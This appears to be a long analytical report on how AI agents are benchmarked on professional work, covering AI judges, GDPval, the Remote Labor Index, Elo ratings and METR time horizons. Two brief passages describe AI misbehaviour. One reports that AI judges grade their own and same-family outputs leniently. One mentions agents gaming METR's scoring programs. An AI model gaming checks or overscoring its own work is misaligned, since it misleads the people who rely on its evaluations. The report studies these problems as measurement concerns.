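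An AI judge's marks can also correlate with experts' marks without matching them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives the example of a judge that marks every paper too harshly by the same amount. Its marks would correlate perfectly with the human ones, but it would fail some papers that people passed. BenGER therefore reports the correlation, the size of the differences between marks, and the κ for agreement on passing or failing.

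Disagreement among experts limits what these studies can show. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two AI judges agreed with experts at κ values of 0.59 and 0.55, while the experts agreed with one another at only 0.48. The evaluators had set a minimum for agreement among the experts in advance, and because the experts fell short of it, the evaluators declined to call either judge adequate. The judges' higher κ values don't make them better than the experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. In one of the studies it covers, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

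### Do expert-written criteria make better judges?

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) provides the most direct test. In one part of the benchmark, agents turn 33 website designs into working pages. Three AI judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, graded the agents' process in 92 runs, once with eight rubrics written by a language model and once with four written by experienced front-end engineers. The expert rubrics described events that a judge could find in the log, such as the agent recording the design's colours and fonts before building any components.

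Average agreement between judges (κ) was 0.46 with the model-written rubrics and 0.60 with the expert-written ones. Gupta and Chandwani call this their main empirical point and conclude that better expert guidance produces better judges.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The number of rubrics fell from eight to four, and judges may agree more easily on a shorter list, whoever writes it. Nearly all the improvement also came from the Google judge agreeing more with the other two, whose agreement with each other barely changed (0.63 to 0.64).

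More importantly, these figures measure agreement among AI judges, which could all be wrong in the same way. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that with clearer rubrics, AI judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. In LH-Bench, κ between the AI judges and a human expert on individual runs was only 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the way the agents worked. The expert and the judges did agree that two of the three agents were better than the third. An AI judge can therefore separate groups of agents over many runs and still be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular page is good.

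In XpertBench, Liu's team showed the AI judge an example before it graded a new answer. The example was GPT-5's answer to the same task, with experts' verdicts and reasons for each criterion. They report that the judge's agreements with experts exceeded its disagreements by 52 percentage points, a larger margin than without the example. If every case counted as either an agreement or a disagreement, the judge agreed with experts 76% of the time.

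### Good work rejected and poor work accepted

A grader's overall error rate combines two kinds of mistake: rejecting criteria that the work met and accepting criteria that it didn't. Gandalf's published results on the banking tasks imply that it made the first mistake on about 7% of the met criteria and the second on about 13% of the unmet ones.

An individual banker was probably more accurate than Gandalf. The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of criteria, and one of them must have been wrong each time. If the senior reviewer changed few other verdicts, the bankers were wrong on about 4% of criteria on average, less than half of Gandalf's 9.2%.

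These errors matter much more under all-pass scoring. A flawless deliverable with 104 criteria would lose about seven to Gandalf's mistakes. It would still score roughly 93% with partial credit, but it would almost certainly fail under all-pass scoring. Even if a judge wrongly rejected only 1% of met criteria, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass this deliverable just 35% of the time. All-pass scoring therefore suits short rubrics better. It works well for Odysseys, which has about six criteria per task.

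Programs also make both kinds of mistake. A test may require one file name or method when another would serve the client equally well, or check that a file exists and opens without checking its contents. Agents' Last Exam includes a final review meant to catch such checks, but doesn't report how often a finished check still misgrades an agent's work. Auditors have found broken graders in other benchmarks. But a program repeats its mistakes exactly, so developers who find one can fix it and rescore every saved file.

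### Judges that favour their own family

AI judges also tend to grade their own work leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test. Using only criteria that an answer had failed, the paper compared how often a judge passed its own answers with how often it passed those of unrelated models.

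On the coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in other models' code. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. Part of the gap may exist because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of the four difficulty groups.

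On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 overscored its own answers by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges. The small model Gemma 3 4B overscored its own by nearly 11, while Meta's Llama models showed little or no such bias. Four points is more than the gap between the top four entries on Agents' Last Exam in late November 2026, though programs do most of the grading there.

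The obvious remedies help only partly. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, found that judges favoured other models from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves. Telling the judges which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Seven of eight judges were still biased without the rubric, which suggests that the criteria don't cause the bias.

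Both studies used written answers or code, so the bias may be larger or smaller for an agent's spreadsheets and slides. Even so, a benchmark that ranks models from the judge's own family should at least report results from a second judge.

Length is another possible source of bias. A longer report has more room to include what a criterion requires, even if the reader has trouble finding it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was correlated with output length, but this doesn't show that padding an answer raises its score. A direct test would be to add useless text to finished deliverables and grade them again.

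### Work that a checklist can't capture

Some qualities can be judged only in the work as a whole, so a grader that checks it part by part may pass poor work. The Remote Labor Index dropped checklists for that reason.

The second part of LH-Bench shows how an AI judge can go wrong on creative work. Agents wrote programs that generated teaching videos and presentations, and specialists in instructional design compared the results. The specialists chose work by two agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, equally often, in 34.2% of comparisons each. The AI judge preferred Gemini CLI's work, with a win rate of 47.8% against 33.1% for Codex. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polished production and too little to accurate content. Across 275 comparisons, the judge agreed with the specialists only 52% of the time, even with its more detailed five-point scale.

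Developers could add criteria for accuracy, pacing and clarity, but someone still has to judge whether the video teaches the subject well. For work like this, it is more reliable to have an expert review the whole deliverable, ideally next to one made by a professional.

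## Grading against the work of a human expert

In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare the agent's finished work with a professional's. GDPval's graders decide which is better. Raters for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. A plain but complete report could lose to a better-looking one in GDPval and still pass in the Remote Labor Index.

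### GDPval's blind comparison

For GDPval's 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited graders from the occupation each task represents. Graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Graders compare a model's deliverable with the human expert's and record a win, a tie or a loss for the model. The researchers ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each deliverable, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That figure is less precise than 1,980 comparisons would suggest, because they all cover the same 220 tasks.

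The comparison is also only partly blind. Patwardhan's team removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the files. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong feelings about AI writing could have favored or penalized a file for these signs. Asking graders to guess which file came from a model would show how serious this problem is.

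### How far the graders agree

To measure agreement, Patwardhan's team gave each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the human's. For two graders with verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂,

agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two identical verdicts count as 1, a win and a tie as 0.5, and a win and a loss as 0. Human experts averaged 70.8% agreement with one another, and OpenAI's GPT-5-based automated grader averaged 65.7% agreement with them.

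The paper describes the automated grader as only 5% below the human level, but graders can reach 50% agreement without judging the work at all. Two graders who picked wins and losses by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, and a grader who called everything a tie would score at least 50% against anyone. The experts' agreement is about 21 points above 50%, and the automated grader's is about 16 points above, or three-quarters as much. The automated grader agreed with experts less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that require internet access or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

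Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence about a single file. Patwardhan's team asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and in about 23% of these ratings the second expert thought the model's work was better. Those cases should not be added to GPT-5's score, because the second group reviewed only losses, and a similar review of its wins would probably have overturned some of them too.

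In the same review, about 29% of the ratings of losing work were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 48% were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5's published win rate was 39.0%. Even if it lost all the rest, bad or catastrophic losses would make up only about 18% of its comparisons.

About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, meaning the work would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In a win-or-tie rate, such a loss counts the same as a loss over a slide deck with slightly too little detail.

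### What a 74% score means

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top official score on GDPval, 74%. Brand and Burnham break this down into 60% wins and 14% ties, so the model lost the other 26%. The standard GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting had 50% wins and 21% ties, or 71% in total. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead is therefore 3 points if ties count as wins and 10 points if they don't.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some human deliverables leave little room for improvement. That is sensible, but it raises the score at which a model equals the experts. If two people do equally good work and graders call 14% of comparisons a tie, each wins 43% and has a win-or-tie rate of 57%. In general, parity on the win-or-tie rate is (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the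 share of ties, rather than 50%.

GPT-5.2 Pro was well past that point, with graders preferring its work more than twice as often as the expert's. But each comparison was with one file by one professional, who might have done better or worse on another day. The result doesn't mean that the model could do 74% of anyone's job. It also doesn't mean that the model could complete 74% of tasks to a usable standard, because graders could prefer its file to a poor one even if neither was usable.

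GDPval's prompts make the work easier than it would be in an office. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan's team cut them to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the task and how to format the result. Graders rated GPT-5's work lower with the shorter prompts, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. Averages across occupations also hide large differences between sectors. In the original tests, the strongest models approached parity with human experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model had a low win rate in some other sectors.

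A high win rate saves less time than one might expect, because somebody has to check the work. Human experts reported an average of 404 minutes per public task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable they were seeing for the first time. Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the model's work isn't good enough. The expected time is

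*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the human's working time. For GPT-5 this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The professional finishes 1.12 times as fast, not 90 times.

By this formula, a model saves no time until its win rate reaches about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. The estimate assumes that a person starts again after every loss, which is too pessimistic because about half of GPT-5's losing files were usable. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, and in that respect it is too optimistic.

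### Plain text, spreadsheets and slides

The original GDPval scores varied a great deal with the type of file the model had to deliver. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these rates for the two leading models:

| Type of deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| PDF | 46% | – |
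| PowerPoint slides | 48% | – |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

The rates for Opus 4.1 appear to include ties, because they are consistent with its overall win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The low rates for plain text are surprising, since language models were first built to produce text.

The Decoder suspects that layout influenced the graders. Neat tables and clear slides can give a model an advantage that it wouldn't have in plain text, even if its content is no better than the expert's. The paper offers some support for this. Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when the researchers instructed it to turn its files into images and inspect them before submission. But they also instructed it to check its work for correctness and avoid wordiness, so appearance may not explain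 the whole gain.

Graders are right to give layout some weight. Before the new instructions, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and a client would reasonably object to those. Layout becomes a problem for the benchmark when a grader, who has an hour to judge a day's work, misses weak analysis because the document looks good.

Another explanation is that the plain-text tasks involved different work. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that these tasks tend to come from different occupations and to be of different kinds. Brand and Burnham describe one GDPval task, writing an email from a government service representative about a retirement savings plan. People who write such emails for a living may be very good at them. Graders may also have recognised AI writing more easily when the work was only prose, and marked it down.

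The plain-text figure is also less certain than the others, because plain text and slides together make up less than 20% of deliverables. The best test of the layout explanation would be to give graders the same words once as plain text and once as a well-designed PDF.

### What a reasonable client would accept

The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is the share of projects on which the agent's work satisfies the raters. Mazeika and colleagues tell raters to judge as a reasonable client would, not by personal taste. Brand and Burnham point out that the published method doesn't go beyond this instruction. They don't know what the developers of either benchmark do to help graders think like a paying customer instead of responding to superficial features.

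Scores on the Remote Labor Index are much lower than on GDPval, and the difference in the question graders answer can't explain the gap. Many of GPT-5's losses on GDPval were acceptable work, so grading on acceptability alone would have raised its score there. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects in October 2025. Across all agents, raters found that 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. Successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

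Scores have since risen quickly. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page has the latest official results, from July 2026. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 240 projects.

| Agent | Date of score | Automation rate | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
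| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's score was slightly higher at first. On 12 July, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported a score of 16.1% in *AI打工大排行* (2026) and explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still far ahead of the others.

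Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from the better conditions that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents, including a second agent that criticises drafts and sends them back for revision. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more per token. Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for these scores, but if the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is roughly 12% to 21%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only five projects apart.

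An automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally, so Mazeika's team also adds up what the human professionals charged for the projects that an agent successfully completed. Manus's total was $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2%, about half its automation rate, because it succeeded on cheaper projects than average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had the same automation rate, but Sonnet's successful projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

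The raters' published agreement of 94.4% is much higher than GDPval's 71%, but it is weak evidence that their method is more reliable, because the raters rejected nearly everything in the original tests. Two raters who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), almost always on a rejection. The figure therefore can't establish that raters agree about which projects deserve to pass. Mazeika's team rechecked every deliverable that raters had marked as successful, which guards against undeserved passes but not undeserved failures. The team expects agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

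Human raters are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the agent's deliverable and the human expert's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The developers set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on work by four earlier models roughly matched the human raters' rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human raters passed 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively.

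The judge ranked the AI models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its scores were two to three times too high. They may have been too high because the judge missed flaws like those in GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign, which paired an attractive picture of the room from an image generator with a crude, untextured 3D model. To notice such flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in 3D software and inspect it, which today's agents do poorly. A threshold that works for one generation of AI models may therefore fail for the next.

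### From pairwise verdicts to Elo ratings

When an agent almost never matches the professional, comparisons between agents are more informative. Two agents may both fail a project, but one may come much closer to what the client wanted. An Elo rating, a method borrowed from chess, turns many such comparisons into one number for each agent. If agents *a* and *b* have ratings *Ra* and *Rb*, the expected result for *a* is

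*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400))

Equal ratings give *E* = 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or an expected win rate of 91%.

In June 2026, two models on AA-Briefcase had ratings of 1587 and 1356. The difference is 231 points, so the exponent is −231/400, or −0.5775. Since 10^(−0.5775) is about 0.264, *E* is 1/1.264, or 79%. If there are no ties, graders should prefer the higher-rated model's work in about four of every five comparisons. A tie usually counts as half a win, so an expected score of 79% could also come from 70 wins, 18 ties and 12 losses in 100 comparisons.

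A model with a 79% win rate beats the weaker model in 79% of comparisons, but it may complete far fewer than 79% of tasks. The leading model on AA-Briefcase at the time passed every check on only 3% of tasks. Artificial Analysis bases the benchmark's combined rating on comparisons of rubric success, quality of analysis and quality of presentation, so a model could gain rating points with better-looking slides even if it met no additional requirements.

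To compare two agents, the Remote Labor Index asks raters which came closer to completing the project and which produced the better work overall. The agent that came closer to completion wins unless both succeeded, in which case the better work wins. This prevents a beautiful but useless deliverable from beating a plain one that nearly meets the brief. Raters were less consistent in these comparisons, choosing the same one of three options 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They directly contradicted each other, with one choosing the first agent and another the second, only 5.9% of the time, or in about 14% of all disagreements.

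Elo ratings can separate agents with similar automation rates. In October 2025, Manus had completed only six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro only two, but their ratings of 509 and 411 imply that raters would prefer Manus's work 64% of the time. The two measures can also rank agents differently. ChatGPT agent had a higher rating than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 454 to 441, but completed fewer projects.

### Ratings with and without human work

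The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every agent's rating would not change any expected win rate. A rating therefore has no meaning outside the pool of agents it came from.

Mazeika's team tie their scale to human performance by including the professionals' deliverables and fixing their rating at 1,000. Under the rating formula, Manus's rating of 509 gives it an expected result of 5.6% against the professionals, but raters found its work at least as good on only 2.5% of projects (its automation rate). A single rating per agent can't reproduce every comparison exactly, so the measured automation rate is the better guide to human parity.

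GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, has no human work in its pool. It uses the 220 public tasks and runs every model in the same harness. As of February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the AI judge Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' deliverables with one another. In June, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 first at 1890 and GPT-5.5 second at 1769, so Opus 4.8 would be expected to win about 67% of comparisons between them. These ratings don't show that either model is far above the human level, and they can't be compared with the 1,000 assigned to professionals on the Remote Labor Index, because the two scales share only a formula.

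Ratings also shift when the model hasn't changed. GPT-5.5, at the same effort setting, fell from 1777 points on Artificial Analysis's April list to 1769 in June, perhaps because new models had joined the pool. Small differences in rating mean little anyway. In March, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-5.4 at 1667 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1633, each with a margin of error of about 40 points. Even without that uncertainty, a 34-point lead implies only a 55% win rate.

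A newer model can have a lower rating than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2 of GDPval-AA, which implies that Astra would win 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done less work on each deliverable. Astra scored higher than Sol on two other office benchmarks.

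A model scored on both GDPval-AA and the official GDPval can be used to compare other models indirectly with human experts. In February, Brand and Burnham observed that Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA. Because GPT-5.2 had won or tied against human experts 71% of the time on the official test, they suggested that Opus 4.6 might beat the 74% record if OpenAI tested it. This is a reasonable guess about how the models rank, but it doesn't measure how Opus 4.6 compares with people. The official test uses human graders and different harnesses, and the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index ranked models almost correctly while overstating their success two- or threefold.

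## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Readers can understand human working time without knowing the benchmark, whereas an Elo rating has meaning only within its own pool of agents, and a win-or-tie rate depends on the files that particular professionals handed in. Working time also allows comparisons between very different models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, note that ordinary benchmarks can't meaningfully compare GPT-2 with o1. GPT-2 scores zero on a test that challenges o1, but both fit on a scale that runs from seconds to days.

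These researchers, who work at METR, also use time because of how agents fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the paper, explains that agents often seem able to do each step but struggle to string many steps together. If so, longer tasks should be harder. On METR's software tasks, the time experts needed did strongly predict whether models succeeded.

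### Where the hours come from

Developers can time people at a task, ask experts for an estimate, or ask someone who did the job how long it took. Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks of professional work whose average task times come from different sources.

| Benchmark | Average human time | Source of the figure | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Experts who did a sample of the tasks | 30% |
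| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts who did the tasks | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Freelancers' reports on past jobs | 4% |

Scores don't fall steadily as tasks get longer. Models did far better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on the two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents, where contributors had revised draft tasks to make them harder for models and agents had to search through irrelevant files. The benchmarks also define success differently. Average hours therefore can't show which of the three benchmarks is hardest for an agent.

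The Remote Labor Index figure is the least certain, because it may include revisions for the client or time spent waiting for a computer to render. Brand and Burnham find it somewhat realistic because the reported hours correlate well with what the freelancers earned. But the correlation would be the same if every freelancer had reported twice the true hours. A few very long projects also pull the average up.

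In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and answers to common questions, a task is a coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a long job isn't always a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, because each fix reveals a new problem. The 60-hour earbud project falls in between, because five animators could make one clip each, but the product has to look the same in all five.

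### How METR calculates a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. The original set had 170, and version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range from looking up a fact to projects that take about 30 hours.

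METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals earn extra for speed or success, according to a review of Kwa and colleagues' paper, and fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or haven't finished after eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For successful attempts of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average about 3.7.

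*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR uses a separate set of tasks to choose a harness for the model, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program or ran out of tokens.

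Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction (*t*/*h*) is 1 and the formula gives 1/2.

In August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, for GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's 80% horizon for the same model as 25 minutes. These two figures determine the curve. For P to be 0.8 at 25 minutes, (25/137)^*b* must equal 0.25, so *b* is about 0.81. The curve then gives these predictions for other lengths:

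| Length of task for a person | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

The same curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

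Repeated attempts therefore help less than the 50% figure suggests. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. If it always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest, that rate drops to 62.5%. Even that gain depends on someone recognising the successful attempt.

### Longer horizons and too few long tasks

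Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period on both the old and new sets of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set.

| Model | Date of estimate | Set of tasks | 50% horizon |
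|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | Original | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Original | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Version 1.1 | About 12 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 appears in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR. Cotra doesn't take that figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

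The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model failed. Only 19 tasks in the set took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. To find the length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs enough long tasks on both sides of that point. With so few, the result can shift by hours depending on a handful of tasks and their human times, which are often estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that even version 1.1 was nearly saturated.

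The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in how the team had fitted the curves. Correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

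METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the new tasks include far longer and more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

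The new tasks address the shortage, but their lengths are estimates. Timing several professionals on a task that takes weeks would be very expensive, so the lengths of the longest tasks may remain the least certain.

### How errors compound

Compounding errors could explain most of the drop in scores from the original OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0. The simplest model assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

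In this model, the agent's success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps. Halving the error rate per step to 0.5% doubles that to 138 steps. Improvements in reliability that look small on short tasks could therefore double time horizons repeatedly.

Real agents can do better or worse than the model predicts. They can repair mistakes, for example by running a program, reading the error message and changing the code. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors would complete a 100-step task about 90% of the time. But one early mistake can also make many later results wrong. An analyst who opens the wrong company's accounts can deliver a useless valuation even if every later calculation is correct.

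GPT-5's horizons don't fit a constant error rate. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but GPT-5's was 5.5 times as long. An agent with a constant error rate and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would complete 9% of eight-hour tasks, whereas METR's curve for GPT-5 predicts 26%. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so some long tasks consist mostly of steps the agent almost always gets right.

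### What long tasks reveal beyond short ones

A low score on long tasks therefore doesn't show that agents get worse as they work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a comparison that benchmark developers could make to check whether they do. It is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

The developers would divide a long task into stages and run the agent on each one separately, starting from a point where all earlier stages are correct. They would then multiply the success rates to predict how often the agent should complete the whole task. Finally, they would run the same agent from start to finish and calculate the "horizon residual":

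residual = ln(predicted success / actual success)

Suppose a programming agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time. The predicted rate for completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, which means its success rate is about a quarter of the predicted rate. A residual near zero would suggest that compounding alone explains the low score. A negative residual would mean the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes.

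Peng's team reviews two programming benchmarks that come close to making this comparison. One of them, SWE-Milestone, has 98 milestones in seven software projects. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they started each milestone from a correct version of the code, but the best agent scored 38% when it continued from its own work.

Compounding could produce a gap this large even if agents had no special weakness on long tasks. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the milestones it reaches, and each milestone depends on the one before. In a chain of nine, it would complete 38% of the milestones on average. SWE-Milestone's dependencies are more complicated, so this example doesn't explain its result, but it shows why the comparison needs a calculated prediction of how much compounding would lower the score.

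ChainSWE contains 304 bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier bugs in the chain had been fixed correctly, and 36.5% when they worked from code containing their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had solved from correct code. Some of those failures may be due to chance variation between attempts, but the average drop of 22 percentage points suggests that the agents' own changes made later work harder.

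A long history can also cause trouble. In SWE-Marathon, which has 20 very large software tasks, none of the 71 runs that compressed their history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have removed something important, or the runs that needed it may already have been failing. An experiment by Akshit Sinha and colleagues provides better evidence. They varied the number of errors they inserted into a model's earlier outputs, keeping the number of turns the same, and the model was more accurate when its history contained fewer errors.

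The residual is also imperfect, because different divisions into stages can give different predictions, and starting an agent at a clean checkpoint may reveal how to approach the task. Peng's team therefore recommend fixing the stages in advance and repeating the calculation with other reasonable divisions.

### An experiment with longer and longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the effect of task length more directly in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (April 2026). They built HORIZON, a benchmark of over 700 tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They lengthened short tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, then collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

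Performance dropped sharply in all four fields, though at different lengths. The robotics results were the most dramatic:

| Length of robotics task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If the longest tasks combined four of the shortest, compounding failures alone would lower GPT-5-mini's score to 74% (0.926⁴), which is ten times its actual score. But the agent had to write its entire plan before the robot moved, so it couldn't see a dropped block and pick it up again. Combined tasks may also be harder than their parts, since stacking one block can knock over another. The sample was also small, as every percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 27, probably from nine tasks run three times each.

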